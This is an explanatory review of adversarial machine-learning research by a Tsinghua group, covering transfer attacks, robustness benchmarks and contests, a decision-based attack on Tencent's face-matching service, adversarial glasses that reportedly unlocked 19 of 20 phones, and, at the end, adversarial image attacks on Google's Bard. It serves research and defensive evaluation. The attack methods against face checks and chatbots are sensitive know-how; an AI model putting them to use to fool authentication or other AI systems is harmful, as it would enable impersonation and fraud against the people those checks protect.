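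The XCiT result depends on the choice of source networks, because one of the six was XCiT-S12, a smaller version of the target. Chen and colleagues point this out. They argue that when an attack averages six networks, the other five outweigh the one that resembles the target, and that CWA prevents this. That is an advantage for an attacker who can guess what kind of network the target is, as the 2017 team did in the targeted track. The result is weaker evidence of how well CWA works against targets unlike any of the source networks.

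The same results also show how much the earlier attacks' success depended on the test setup. Against HGD, the plain iterative attack succeeded on 78.0% of images and MI-FGSM on slightly fewer, 76.2%. Adding translation-invariant smoothing lowered the rate to 73.5%. In the 2019 tests, which used four undefended source networks, smoothing had almost doubled MI-FGSM's success rate against HGD.

Like the translation-invariant paper, this one uses the contest's data, its top two defences and the team's own attack. It also builds on the MI-FGSM paper's comparison between attacking and training.

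### What did independent tests find?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. For most of the tests, they generated adversarial images on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 and 10 steps, and tested them on 13 networks. The averages below include results on ResNet-50, so they overstate how well the attacks transfer to other networks.

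One of the attacks, NI-FGSM, was introduced by Lin and colleagues and uses a different form of momentum, based on an idea from the mathematician Yurii Nesterov. It computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to carry the image, instead of at the image's current position.

| Attack | HGD | Network with adversarial training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
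| MI-FGSM | 17.9% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 18.2% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| MI-FGSM, smoothed gradient | 25.4% | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| MI-FGSM, diverse inputs | 42.0% | 41.4% | 49.6% |
| MEF, best gradient-based attack | 86.7% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS, best attack using altered inputs | 98.1% | 60.9% | 91.2% |

Momentum still beats the plain iterative attack by more than 10 points here, but the type of momentum hardly matters. Li and colleagues found the same in 2023, using a budget of 8 and ten networks that each served as both source and target. Their three strongest combinations differed only in the type of momentum and left the targets with average accuracies of 42.42%, 42.45% and 42.46%. MI-FGSM came third, by a margin too small to be meaningful.

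The translation-invariant attack hardly helps on average, but its effect varies greatly between targets. Its smoothing raised success from 17.9% to 25.4% on HGD, and from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, a newer defence that also cleans the image first. On Swin, an undefended vision transformer (a newer type of network), it lowered success from 28.1% to 19.0%. So smoothing still helps attacks get past defences, as Dong and colleagues intended, but it isn't a general improvement.

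CWA did worse than plain averaging, the method it was meant to replace, when Wang and colleagues built images on four undefended networks of different designs. CWA averaged 59.7%, compared with 66.8% for plain averaging, and on HGD it reached 42.7%, compared with 63.0%. The test differed from the original experiment, which included source networks with adversarial training. CWA also fooled ResNet-50, one of the networks it was built on, only 87.1% of the time, compared with 99.4% for plain averaging, so its settings may not have suited this group of networks. Even so, the large gains in the original paper don't carry over to every set of source networks.

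Wang and colleagues nevertheless list CWA among four methods that they say outperform plain averaging, although three of the four do worse than averaging in their own results. The idea of searching for flat regions has fared better than CWA itself, because MEF, the strongest of the gradient-based attacks, also uses it.

### Problems with the comparisons

Many published gains came from comparisons with weak or badly matched attacks. Wang and colleagues tested 24 gradient-based attacks newer than MI-FGSM, and three scored below it and one tied. Reported scores for the same attack also vary between papers. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that one competing paper's results for MI-FGSM, diverse inputs and translation invariance were "quite different" from those in other work, possibly because of different settings. The competing paper had no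 released code and gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce its method.

Differences in computing time also make comparisons between attacks unfair. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2023), a review of mistakes in testing black-box attacks, criticises giving every attack the same number of steps. An attacker cares about success within a given time, and a fast attack can take more steps in that time. The 2026 benchmark also fixes the number of steps. Several of the newer attacks compute gradients at many points in each step, while MI-FGSM computes only one gradient, so part of their lead may come from extra computation, though the benchmark's success rates alone don't show how much.

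A different problem is that keeping old targets can make attacks look more powerful than they are, although it makes results easier to compare over time. In 2021, three years after white-box attacks had reduced HGD's accuracy to zero, *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* still called it and the contest's second- and third-placed entries "advanced defense models". HGD remains a target in the 2026 benchmark. Between MI-FGSM and MEF, success rose by almost 69 percentage points on HGD but by 7 on the network with adversarial training, where most of the initial success probably came from photographs the network misclassifies even without an attack.

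Dong et al. and Chen et al. both used the contest's set of 1,000 images, and the 2026 benchmark appears to use the same set, judging by its size and description. Researchers who adjust their attacks on the same images for years may overfit the attacks to those images.

Li and colleagues found a smaller bias in many papers' tests, which left out the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers usually do before classifying an image. Including these steps raised the targets' average accuracy under the plain iterative attack from 86.16% to 87.79%.

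A more basic objection is that the tests give the attacker too much knowledge. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that attackers in such studies usually have the target's training data and know how many categories it can choose from. They found that this makes transfer look more successful. Their study concerns universal attacks, in which one perturbation has to work on many images, but the Tsinghua papers' image-classification tests share the assumption, since their source networks and targets had all learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *SoK* (2024), a separate review of what attackers know, reports that transfer attacks with access to training data and training methods can do almost as well as white-box attacks. It also found that only two of the papers it studied had used an existing evaluation framework.

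This matters most for claims about real products. A company that starts from a public ImageNet network gives the attacker roughly the knowledge these tests assume. For a company that trains its own network on private photographs with its own categories, the published success rates are probably too high.

### MI-FGSM as a standard part

By 2026 MI-FGSM was far behind the best attacks, but researchers still used it constantly as a component. Wang and colleagues divide transfer attacks into six families and use MI-FGSM as the default optimiser in four of them, including the family that contains OPS. New attacks in those four families typically change the image, the loss or the source network and keep the 2017 momentum update.

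Other researchers have tried to fix the update rule itself. In 2025 Tao and colleagues listed eight later momentum attacks and objected that all of them still use the sign of the gradient, which can keep an attack from converging. Their replacement, AdaMI, scales each pixel's step by the size of its past momentum. They prove that it converges for convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. The proof doesn't cover the attacks people run in practice, because a neural network's loss isn't convex.

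Targeted attacks have changed the most since the contest, when the team's own targeted images rarely transferred even at a budget of 48. In the 2026 benchmark, an attack called L2T, which learns which distortions to apply to the image, used only ResNet-50 and a budget of 16. It produced the intended label for 79.4% of images on Inception v3 and 86.8% on HGD, but only 0.2% on the network with adversarial training.

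## How did the group move from entering contests to building benchmarks?

TSAIL won another contest in 2018, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) CTF. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a common format for hacking contests. GeekPwn, a Chinese hacking competition, invited six teams to the event at DEF CON, a security convention in Las Vegas. Each team had to alter images so that a randomly drawn opponent's classifier would give them a chosen wrong label, while defending its own classifier against images from other teams. Teams could not query an opponent's model, so their attacks again had to transfer.

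According to an article on Alibaba Cloud's website, the team again built its images on several public networks at once and again used momentum. The article describes two defences, Pang's reversed labels and fixed central points, and doesn't mention HGD. It is a poor source, apparently machine-translated from Chinese, and doesn't make clear whether the team used both defences on the day. It also gives no placing for TSAIL in CAAD's online contest, and a win against five other teams doesn't imply a win in a larger field.

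### Allowing queries and measuring distance

The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NIPS 2018 had stricter rules than the 2017 contest. Attackers could query their targets up to 1,000 times per image, though they saw only the label that the target chose. Brendel and colleagues also dropped the perturbation budget. Attackers tried to fool each classifier with the smallest possible change, and a defence did well if even the best attacks needed large ones. For a defence m and an image s, the organisers first found

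d(s, m) = min over a in A₅ of ‖s − a(s, m)‖₂

where A₅ is the set of the five best attacks, a(s, m) is the image that attack a makes against m, and ‖·‖₂ is the overall size of the change. The defence's score was the median of d over all images.

Suppose the five attacks need changes of size 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2 to fool a defence on some photograph. The defence scores 2 on that photograph, the smallest of the five. In 2017, a defence that resisted four of the five attacks would have earned four-fifths of the points. Taking the median across images can also hide failures, because a defence that tiny changes can fool on 49% of images can score as well as one with no such images.

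TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that was later involved in the confusion over weight decay, won the defence track. Its paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), reports that attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, says that more than 60 teams competed, that most of the winning models used some form of ensemble adversarial training, and that denoisers were "notably absent". The information about the models comes from personal correspondence, but it fits what happened to HGD when researchers attacked it directly.

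### Why one number is not enough

By 2019 Dong, Pang and Zhu were criticising the way contests kept score. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls two common measures too simple. It cites the report on the 2017 contest for the first, accuracy at a chosen perturbation budget, and the 2018 challenge for the second, the size of the smallest successful perturbation. Dong, Pang and Zhu had helped to write the 2017 report, so the citation documents a link between their contest experience and the benchmark, though the criticism applies to the whole field.

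An appendix criticises DeepSec, an earlier testing platform, for attacking defences with images built on undefended models and for averaging robustness. HGD's original tests had the first fault and the 2017 ranking had the second, but the appendix mentions neither. The slides for the 2020 conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* by Dong, Fu and colleagues, give an "arms race" between attacks and defences as the reason for the project. They list HGD as one of the defences, followed by the adaptive attacks of 2018.

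The benchmark tests classifiers under a wide range of threat models, meaning assumptions about what an attacker wants, may change and knows. It covers targeted and non-targeted attacks, and it limits either the largest change to any pixel value or the overall size of the perturbation. Attackers have one of four levels of access:

| Type of attack | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| White-box | The model's structure, parameters and gradients, and knowledge of its defence |
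| Transfer | Training data, but no access to the model |
| Score-based | Queries that return the model's probabilities |
| Decision-based | Queries that return only the chosen label |

The paper lists 15 attacks and 16 defences, but these include only 12 distinct attacks and 13 distinct defences. It counts FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM twice each, as white-box attacks and as transfer attacks. Two of the entries listed as defences are ordinary networks included for comparison, and JPEG compression appears twice, once for CIFAR-10 and once for ImageNet.

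The group's main benchmark has no result for HGD, its most famous defence. The paper cites HGD but doesn't explain the omission, although HGD met the team's requirement for public code and trained networks. Dong and colleagues deliberately included several defences that others had already broken, among them the 2017 runner-up's random resizing and padding. The omission may mean little, since they also left out two of their own newer attacks, the translation-invariant attack and P-RGF.

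### How a robustness curve works

A robustness curve shows a defence's accuracy at every perturbation budget instead of at one. To draw it, the team searches for the smallest budget at which an attack fools the defence on each image. Accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images that need more than ε. Here is an invented example with five images and two defences:

| Defence | Smallest successful budgets | Accuracy at ε = 4 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Median |
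|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 6, 9, 20 | 60% | 40% | 6 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 100% | 0% | 7 |

B is better at a budget of 4 and A is better at 8, so the choice of budget would determine the winner of a contest that used only one. The median favours B but does not show that B fails completely at 8. Each of the older measures is only one point on the curve, either the accuracy at a chosen budget or the budget at which accuracy crosses 50%.

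A second type of curve plots accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of steps or queries, with the budget fixed. If one defence's accuracy falls to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, both have the same worst-case accuracy, but the second takes more work to defeat.

The paper's main example of defenses changing rank compares TRADES with ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10. With no attack, PGD training has 87.3% accuracy and TRADES has 84.9%. Under white-box attack, TRADES is more accurate at a perturbation budget of about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale but less accurate at about 38, so the accuracy curves cross twice.

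The crossing at large budgets matters less than the paper suggests. By a budget of 13, both defences fail on more than half of the images under every white-box attack for which the paper gives figures. PGD training regains its lead only at budgets far above the 8 that both were trained for, where neither defence is much use. The early crossing matters more in practice, because it shows how much accuracy TRADES loses when nobody is attacking.

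### What the benchmark found

The paper also gives conventional results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The table shows the accuracy of six of the eight models under non-targeted attacks. NES and NATTACK are both score-based attacks, each limited to 20,000 queries per image.

| Model | No attack | I-FGSM, white-box | I-FGSM, transfer | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
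| PGD training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random noise and ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Diverse ensemble (Pang and colleagues) | 94.1% | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

Adversarial training with PGD-style attacks produced the most robust models overall, which also held up against perturbations they had not trained on. Defences that add randomness did well against query-based attacks, because an attacker who estimates the gradient from changes in the output cannot separate the effect of a small input change from the noise. NATTACK, which instead searches for a good distribution of perturbations, largely overcame this problem.

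Dong, Pang and Zhu deserve credit for reporting that their own diverse ensemble did badly. NATTACK, which doesn't use gradients, reduced its accuracy to 2.4%, while the white-box attack left it at 12.2%. A larger drop from the gradient-free attack is a typical sign of gradient masking, so the white-box figure probably overstates the ensemble's robustness. This also casts doubt on the 30.4% in the 2019 ensemble paper, which came from a ten-step gradient attack at a smaller budget on different networks.

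The benchmark also showed that momentum improved transfer on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, where MI-FGSM transferred no better than I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because plain iterative attacks overfit more when images are larger.

The ordinary network's 70.3% in the transfer column is weak evidence of how well an undefended classifier would resist a sensible transfer attack, even though the network appears as robust as the adversarially trained ones. The team had built nearly all the transferred images on the TRADES network, because images from weaker models rarely fooled the two strongest defences. That choice suits a test of strong defences, but an attacker facing an ordinary network would build images on another ordinary network.

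### From RealSafe to ARES

The team wrote new software for these experiments and released it as RealSafe, a name that RealAI also used for a commercial product. Existing libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox each had fewer than 10 of the 15 attacks, mostly white-box ones, and neither included the defenders' own trained networks. According to the slides, RealSafe had 11 attacks, 16 ready-to-use models and tools for drawing both kinds of curve. It worked with models from TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for neural networks.

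The group later renamed the library ARES, for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety. Researchers could run the same attack code on their own defences, which reduced the risk of the badly set-up tests that the 2017 organisers had warned about, though shared code can't ensure that an attack is strong enough.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A different approach, AutoAttack, became the common standard. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for a minimal perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model without using gradients, which helps expose gradient masking.

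A defence gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four attacks. If two attacks each fool the defence on 50 of 100 images, together they may fool it on anywhere from 50 to 100. This scoring is harsher than the worst-case score of 2017, which used whichever single attack did the most damage overall.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard of more than 120 models around AutoAttack. It criticises the Tsinghua benchmark directly, for testing only a few defences on CIFAR-10, omitting some of the best attacks and defences, and accepting any kind of model. It also says that in a few cases the benchmark showed higher robustness than the defenders themselves had claimed, which suggests that the attacks were too weak. (The count of "a few" includes only five of the CIFAR-10 defences and none on ImageNet.)

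The complaint about weak attacks is the most serious, because a weak attack makes the whole robustness curve too high. Dong and colleagues had used the same settings against every defence, with 20 steps for the iterative white-box attacks. AutoAttack was therefore the better tool for ranking defences in 2020. A single agreed number also makes it easy to see whether a new method improves on the old ones.

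The group soon used AutoAttack too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020), its study of training settings, mentions the robustness curves but relies mainly on PGD and AutoAttack. Even researchers who knew the curves well apparently found a single number more convenient for comparing many training runs.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack because detectors could easily recognise its images. On CIFAR-10, they missed at most 7% of AutoAttack's images but 41% to 55% of those from two other attacks, DeepFool and C&W. This matters to a company that can reject suspicious inputs, but it doesn't make AutoAttack a bad test of a classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to fool it, as the 2018 critics fooled HGD's denoiser.

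*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but points out that it contains only robust models. Users therefore can't see from the leaderboard how much ordinary accuracy they would give up by choosing one.

### Running a contest of their own

In 2021 TSAIL and Alibaba's security group organised a contest with a workshop at CVPR. More than 1,600 teams entered, according to *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021). Entrants used ARES to write attacks against defences that the organisers supplied. The first round used 15 known models. The best 100 teams advanced to a second round with 15 secret models, and the best 20 of those advanced to a final that used the same secret models with more images.

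The later models were secret, but the attacks were still white-box because each attack program could compute gradients on the model while it ran. All the defences used adversarial training. The organisers chose them because they were the strongest available, gave the same answer every time and had usable gradients.

| | NIPS 2017 | NIPS 2018 | CVPR 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Attacks and defences | Attacks and defences | Attacks only |
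| Access to the target | None | 1,000 queries per image, label only | Outputs and gradients |
| Limit on changes | 4, 8, 12 or 16 per pixel value | None, smaller changes score better | 8 on CIFAR-10, 4 on ImageNet |
| Score | Average over opponents | Median smallest change | Average over 15 chosen models |

The 2021 contest gave attackers the same access that had been used to defeat HGD in 2018. It still ranked them by their average score at one budget per dataset, the kind of score the group had criticised two years earlier. Averaging did less harm this time because there were no weak entries for attackers to score easy points against. The choice of models still mattered, and six of the 15 models in the final came from papers with Pang as first author.

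Computing time was probably one reason for the simple score. Each attack could average at most 100 gradient calculations and 200 predictions per image, and had three hours in total on one graphics processor. A full curve would have required many attacks on every image.

Because of the limit, teams had to choose which images to focus on. The third-placed team, S3L, estimated that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were nearly impossible, so the result depended on the remaining 10% or so. Its program first tried a larger perturbation, such as twice the budget, and then shrank it to the permitted size. If the larger perturbation failed, the program skipped that image and saved its steps for others.

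The winners, a team called green hand from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, also skipped images that looked hopeless. They restarted the attack 17 times from different points, with more steps in later restarts, and reduced the step size within each one:

ηᵢ = ½ (η_max − η_min) (1 + cos(π · (i mod T) / T)) + η_min

Here ηᵢ is the size of step i and T is the number of steps in a restart. The steps start at the maximum, shrink to about half of it midway and end close to the minimum. The large early steps search widely and the small later ones settle on a peak, much like the shrinking steps that improved MI-FGSM in the 2026 tests.

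The second-placed team, UM-SIAT, worked on the loss function. If a network gives the correct label a score of 40 and the highest-scoring wrong label 10, the correct label's probability is so close to 1 that the computer may round it to 1, and the gradient vanishes. The team divided all the scores by the gap between those two, which is 30 in this example. This reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to about 73% (with only two labels), so the attack has a gradient to follow again.

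Teams were scored on the percentage of images that the defences misclassified, including any they would have got wrong without an attack. The top six scored between 50.887 and 51.104, so the ranking within that group means little. The contest's more useful result was a faster way to test defences. The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which its designers had entered in the contest, lowered the measured accuracy of five CIFAR-10 defences only 0.06 to 0.10 points further than AutoAttack did, but it needed about a sixth as many gradient calculations and less than a tenth as many predictions.

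A second track, run by the same partners, allowed "unrestricted" attacks on ImageNet, with no fixed limit on pixel changes. Alibaba's Tianchi platform hosted it, and the platform's *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI* page advertised a top prize of $20,000 and a fast track into jobs at Alibaba Security for the best 20 teams. Recruitment was evidently part of Alibaba's interest. The report on the track, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), again lists contributors from Tsinghua, Alibaba and RealAI.

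After the contest the organisers opened a website, ARES-Bench, where users could submit attacks and defences to test against each other. It included the contest's top five attacks. The group also kept competing, and in 2022 a team that included Dong and two of his collaborators on the next ARES study, Liu Chang and Xiang Wenzhao, won the robustness-evaluation track of another contest, the International Algorithm Case Competition.

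### The 2023 study

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to 55 ImageNet models, including ordinary ones, and used AutoAttack to draw the robustness curves. This combined the best feature of each approach: a strong standard attack and a full range of budgets.

It also produced a better example of two defences swapping rank as the perturbation budget grows. The team trained one of them, a ResNet-152, against perturbations of 4. The other, the feature-denoising network, is also based on ResNet-152, but its designers had trained it against perturbations of 16. At a budget of 4, the first has 46.7% accuracy and the second 41.0%, but at 8 the denoising network is ahead. Unlike the crossing between TRADES and PGD training at 38, this one happens at budgets that researchers often use, and the obvious cause is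 the difference in training budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in budget also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, an older design that includes ResNet.

The study's other subject is natural robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual photographs, drawings, blur and other changes that nobody designed to fool it. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is an "inherent" trade-off, in which adversarial training makes a model better against attacks and worse at this. Their average for natural robustness includes three ordinary test sets, so part of the drop is just lower everyday accuracy. The table gives averages for the other seven, calculated from their results:

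| Network | Ordinary accuracy, before and after adversarial training | Seven shifted datasets, before and after | AutoAttack, ε = 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.2%, 72.4% | 21.5, 20.9 | 46.7% |
| ConvNext-L | 84.3%, 78.1% | 37.6, 30.7 | 60.1% |
| Swin-B | 83.4%, 76.8% | 32.0, 27.9 | 57.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.8%, 73.4% | 19.9, 25.2 | 49.7% |

The trade-off is clear for ConvNext and Swin, almost absent for ResNet-152 and reversed for ViT-B, so "inherent" is too strong a word. Adversarial training can also help or hurt the same model depending on the type of change. It raised Swin-B's accuracy on sketches from 32.4% to 39.3% but lowered it from 25.5% to 15.5% on ObjectNet, which shows objects from odd angles and against odd backgrounds. Liu and colleagues think such training teaches a network to rely more on shape than on texture, which helps it recognize drawings but not a chair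 lying on its side.

The most robust model, the transformer Swin-L, kept 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4, compared with 49.6% for the best RobustBench model tested. ConvNext-L, a convolutional network with a modern design, kept 60.1%, which is 22 fewer correct images than Swin-L in a test of 1,000. Liu and colleagues therefore credit the robustness more to modern design features than to the attention mechanism that defines transformers.

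Training details also made a large difference. A smaller Swin model improved from 48.7% to 55.6% when the team added standard techniques against overfitting. Most of the gain came from Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Training first on a much larger image collection made models much more robust to natural changes, raising the largest ViT's average across ten datasets from 35.4 to 57.4, but it had no consistent effect on resistance to attacks.

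### Beyond image classifiers

The group then applied the benchmark approach to multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in words. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 20 of these models on 32 tasks. Its senior authors include Dong and Zhu, both listed under Tsinghua and RealAI. Chen Huanran, the first author of the Common Weakness Attack paper, also took part.

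A multimodal model can fail in ways that a classifier cannot, such as inventing facts or revealing someone's personal details, so measuring accuracy under attack is no longer enough. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents an extended version called MultiTrust-X, which divides trustworthiness into truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. Robustness covers adversarial and natural changes, as in the 2023 study. MultiTrust-X also examines ways to reduce the problems it measures.

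## How did the research become tests of commercial systems?

The group's benchmarks mostly covered models that anyone can download, but companies that sell recognition services usually keep their models private, so a tester sees only the service's output. Dong Yinpeng attacked one such service in work he did mostly as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent. According to his Tsinghua profile page, the internship ran from July to September 2018, less than a year after the contest.

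### Attacking a face-matching service

In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. They assumed the attacker could send images to the program and learn only its yes-or-no answer. Most earlier attacks on face recognition needed access to the model itself.

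An attacker might want to avoid being recognised, which the paper calls dodging, or to pass as somebody else, which it calls impersonation. If x is the original photograph and f is the program, both attacks try to solve

min over x′ of ‖x′ − x‖₂, with f(x′) = the answer the attacker wants

A yes-or-no answer provides no gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves the answer the same. To impersonate someone, the attack therefore starts from that person's photograph, which the program already accepts, and gradually changes it to look more like the original image. At each step it tries a random change and keeps it if the program still accepts the image and the image is closer to the original.

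Purely random changes almost never help. Dong and colleagues prove that the chance of a useful one shrinks with the square of the number of values in the image. For their face images, which have 37,632 values, their formula gives a chance of at most about 1 in 35,000, assuming their step size and equal variation in every direction. They therefore add a small move towards the original image to every try. The attack makes that move larger when more than a fifth of recent tries have worked, and smaller when fewer have. It also searches a coarser grid of 45 × 45 points and favours the places where earlier changes succeeded.

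The table shows how much the attacks had to change an image to impersonate someone, with up to 10,000 queries per pair. The figures are typical changes per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, converted from the paper's averages. The targets were ArcFace, a published research model, and the face-matching service on Tencent's AI Open Platform.

| Attack | ArcFace (500 pairs) | Tencent's service (10 pairs) |
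|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' attack | 1.6 | 13 |
| Boundary attack | 8.8 | 33 |
| Optimisation-based attack | 15 | 33 |

The new attack needed much smaller changes than the older ones, but fooling Tencent's service took changes about eight times as large as fooling ArcFace did. A success rate would mean little, because the attack begins with an image that already passes. The attack is better judged by whether the final image would look normal to a person. In the paper's examples, it looked far closer to the original than the older attacks' images did.

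The test was also quite different from a real break-in. Tencent's service returned a similarity score, and Dong and colleagues chose 90 as the cut-off for a match. A bank that required 95 would have been harder to fool. They uploaded image files directly, while an impostor with a phone has to get past its camera and can't make thousands of attempts. Three of the authors worked at Tencent AI Lab, so the test looks more like a company letting researchers probe its own product than an outside attack.

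The method takes little from the 2017 entries. It adapts an existing evolution strategy, which searches by trial and selection, and the paper cites MI-FGSM only as an example of a transfer attack. The yes-or-no setting is closer to that of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers received only labels. Dong and Cheng Shuyu came second in the challenge's untargeted attack track.

Researchers outside Tsinghua also tested live services. Liu and colleagues had attacked Clarifai in 2016, and *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) came out three months before the contest opened. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested the same Google service on 50 random images, trying to remove the top three labels from each. At a hacking event in Shanghai in October 2018, a team called iyswim made Amazon's celebrity recogniser identify the television host Jiang Changjian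 as Arnold Schwarzenegger. A team of the same name had finished second to Tsinghua in the 2017 defence contest. The organiser of the Shanghai event, GeekPwn (2018), announced that iyswim had won its live contest and TSAIL had come third.

### A company from the university

RealAI started in July 2018 with the backing of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a RealAI recruitment notice (2025). Boynton (2018), in *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician*, reported the institute's founding on 13 July of that year. Its head, Zhang Bo, had written papers with Dong and Zhu before the contest.

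RealAI's notice doesn't name the company's founders. Tian Tian was chief executive by mid-2024, according to TMTPost's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*. Of the six people on the 2017 team, Zhu and Dong have the clearest ties to the company, because both list it as an affiliation on later papers. Those papers don't show when the ties began or what roles the two men had. Dong was at Tencent in the month RealAI started, so he was probably not working full-time for RealAI then.

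Xiao Zihao is another likely link. He was a master's student on TSAIL's team for the 2018 CAAD online contest, with Dong, Pang and Du Chao. The team came second in two tracks and third in the other. He later co-wrote the group's 2020 benchmark paper.

Dong and Xiao helped write *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese framework for AI security from December 2020. The contributing organisations included RealAI, Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not Tsinghua, so Dong and Xiao probably took part on RealAI's behalf.

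No known statement by RealAI or its founders, in Chinese or English, gives the 2017 wins as a reason for starting the company. GeekPwn's 2018 announcement mentions the three titles only to introduce TSAIL as a contest team, and it doesn't mention RealAI. The lack of a statement is weak evidence that the wins played no part, because job advertisements and product launches are unlikely to explain why a company exists. The founding date fits the university's plans for its new institute at least as well as it fits the contest.

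RealAI's testing platform and the group's open-source library, now called ARES, were both named RealSafe. This shows that the research and the business were close, though not how much code they shared. Craft's company profile, *RealAI*, lists "AI system security detection" and an "AI firewall" among the products, so RealAI could look for weaknesses in a customer's system and also sell protection against them.

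### Nineteen phones out of twenty

RealAI's best-known demonstration came in January 2021. Testers tried to unlock other people's phones while wearing glasses printed with a pattern generated from a photograph of the phone's owner. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that the glasses unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes, failing only on an iPhone 11. The 19 were Android phones from the five biggest Chinese brands, ranging from cheap models to a flagship released the month before.

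RealAI also said it had got past the face checks in some government and financial apps, and had opened a bank account online in the phone owner's name. This is more serious than unlocking a phone, which someone usually has to steal first, because a fraudster could open an account without ever meeting the victim.

These are RealAI's own results. Kang doesn't name anyone outside the company who checked them, or say how many testers there were or how many attempts they made on each phone. The article also doesn't mention a control, such as plain glasses or an ordinary printed photograph of the owner. Some phones might have unlocked for a simple photograph, in which case the adversarial pattern was unnecessary.

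A count of unlocked phones also doesn't show how often the trick worked on each one. A phone that unlocks for a false face once in 50 attempts and one that unlocks 45 times would both count as failures in RealAI's total, although the second is far less secure. IOActive (2025), a security firm that tests face unlock on commercial phones, measures this difference with the spoof acceptance rate, which comes from Android's compatibility rules.

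The iPhone may have resisted the attack because Apple's Face ID uses infrared light to measure the shape of a face, while many Android phones rely on the ordinary front camera. A printed pattern changes how a face looks to a camera but hardly changes its shape. Only one iPhone was tested, which is too few to confirm this explanation.

Sharif and colleagues had already used adversarial glasses against face recognition in 2016, but they had full access to the model, a condition Dong and colleagues called unrealistic in their 2019 paper. The phones RealAI tested were closed products, so the pattern had probably transferred from other models. In the same year as RealAI's test, Xiao, Dong, Zhu and others published a paper on this kind of transfer, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. Kang's report describes RealAI's algorithm too briefly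 to tell whether the company used the same technique.

Later research gives reasons for caution about face attacks. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, say it is hard to judge how much of a threat the different attacks pose. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who developed an attack using glasses and infrared lasers, write that earlier physical attacks often look suspicious, fail when conditions change or have limited success in practice. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models* points out that complete systems often include a separate check for fake faces, which catches many adversarial examples. RealAI tested whole phones and apps, including whatever checks they had, so this last objection applies less to its demonstration than to most laboratory results.

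### Google's Bard and its rivals

In September 2023 the group turned to chatbots that accept pictures. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered photographs so that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, would describe them wrongly. They again had no access to the model, so they relied entirely on transfer from other models.

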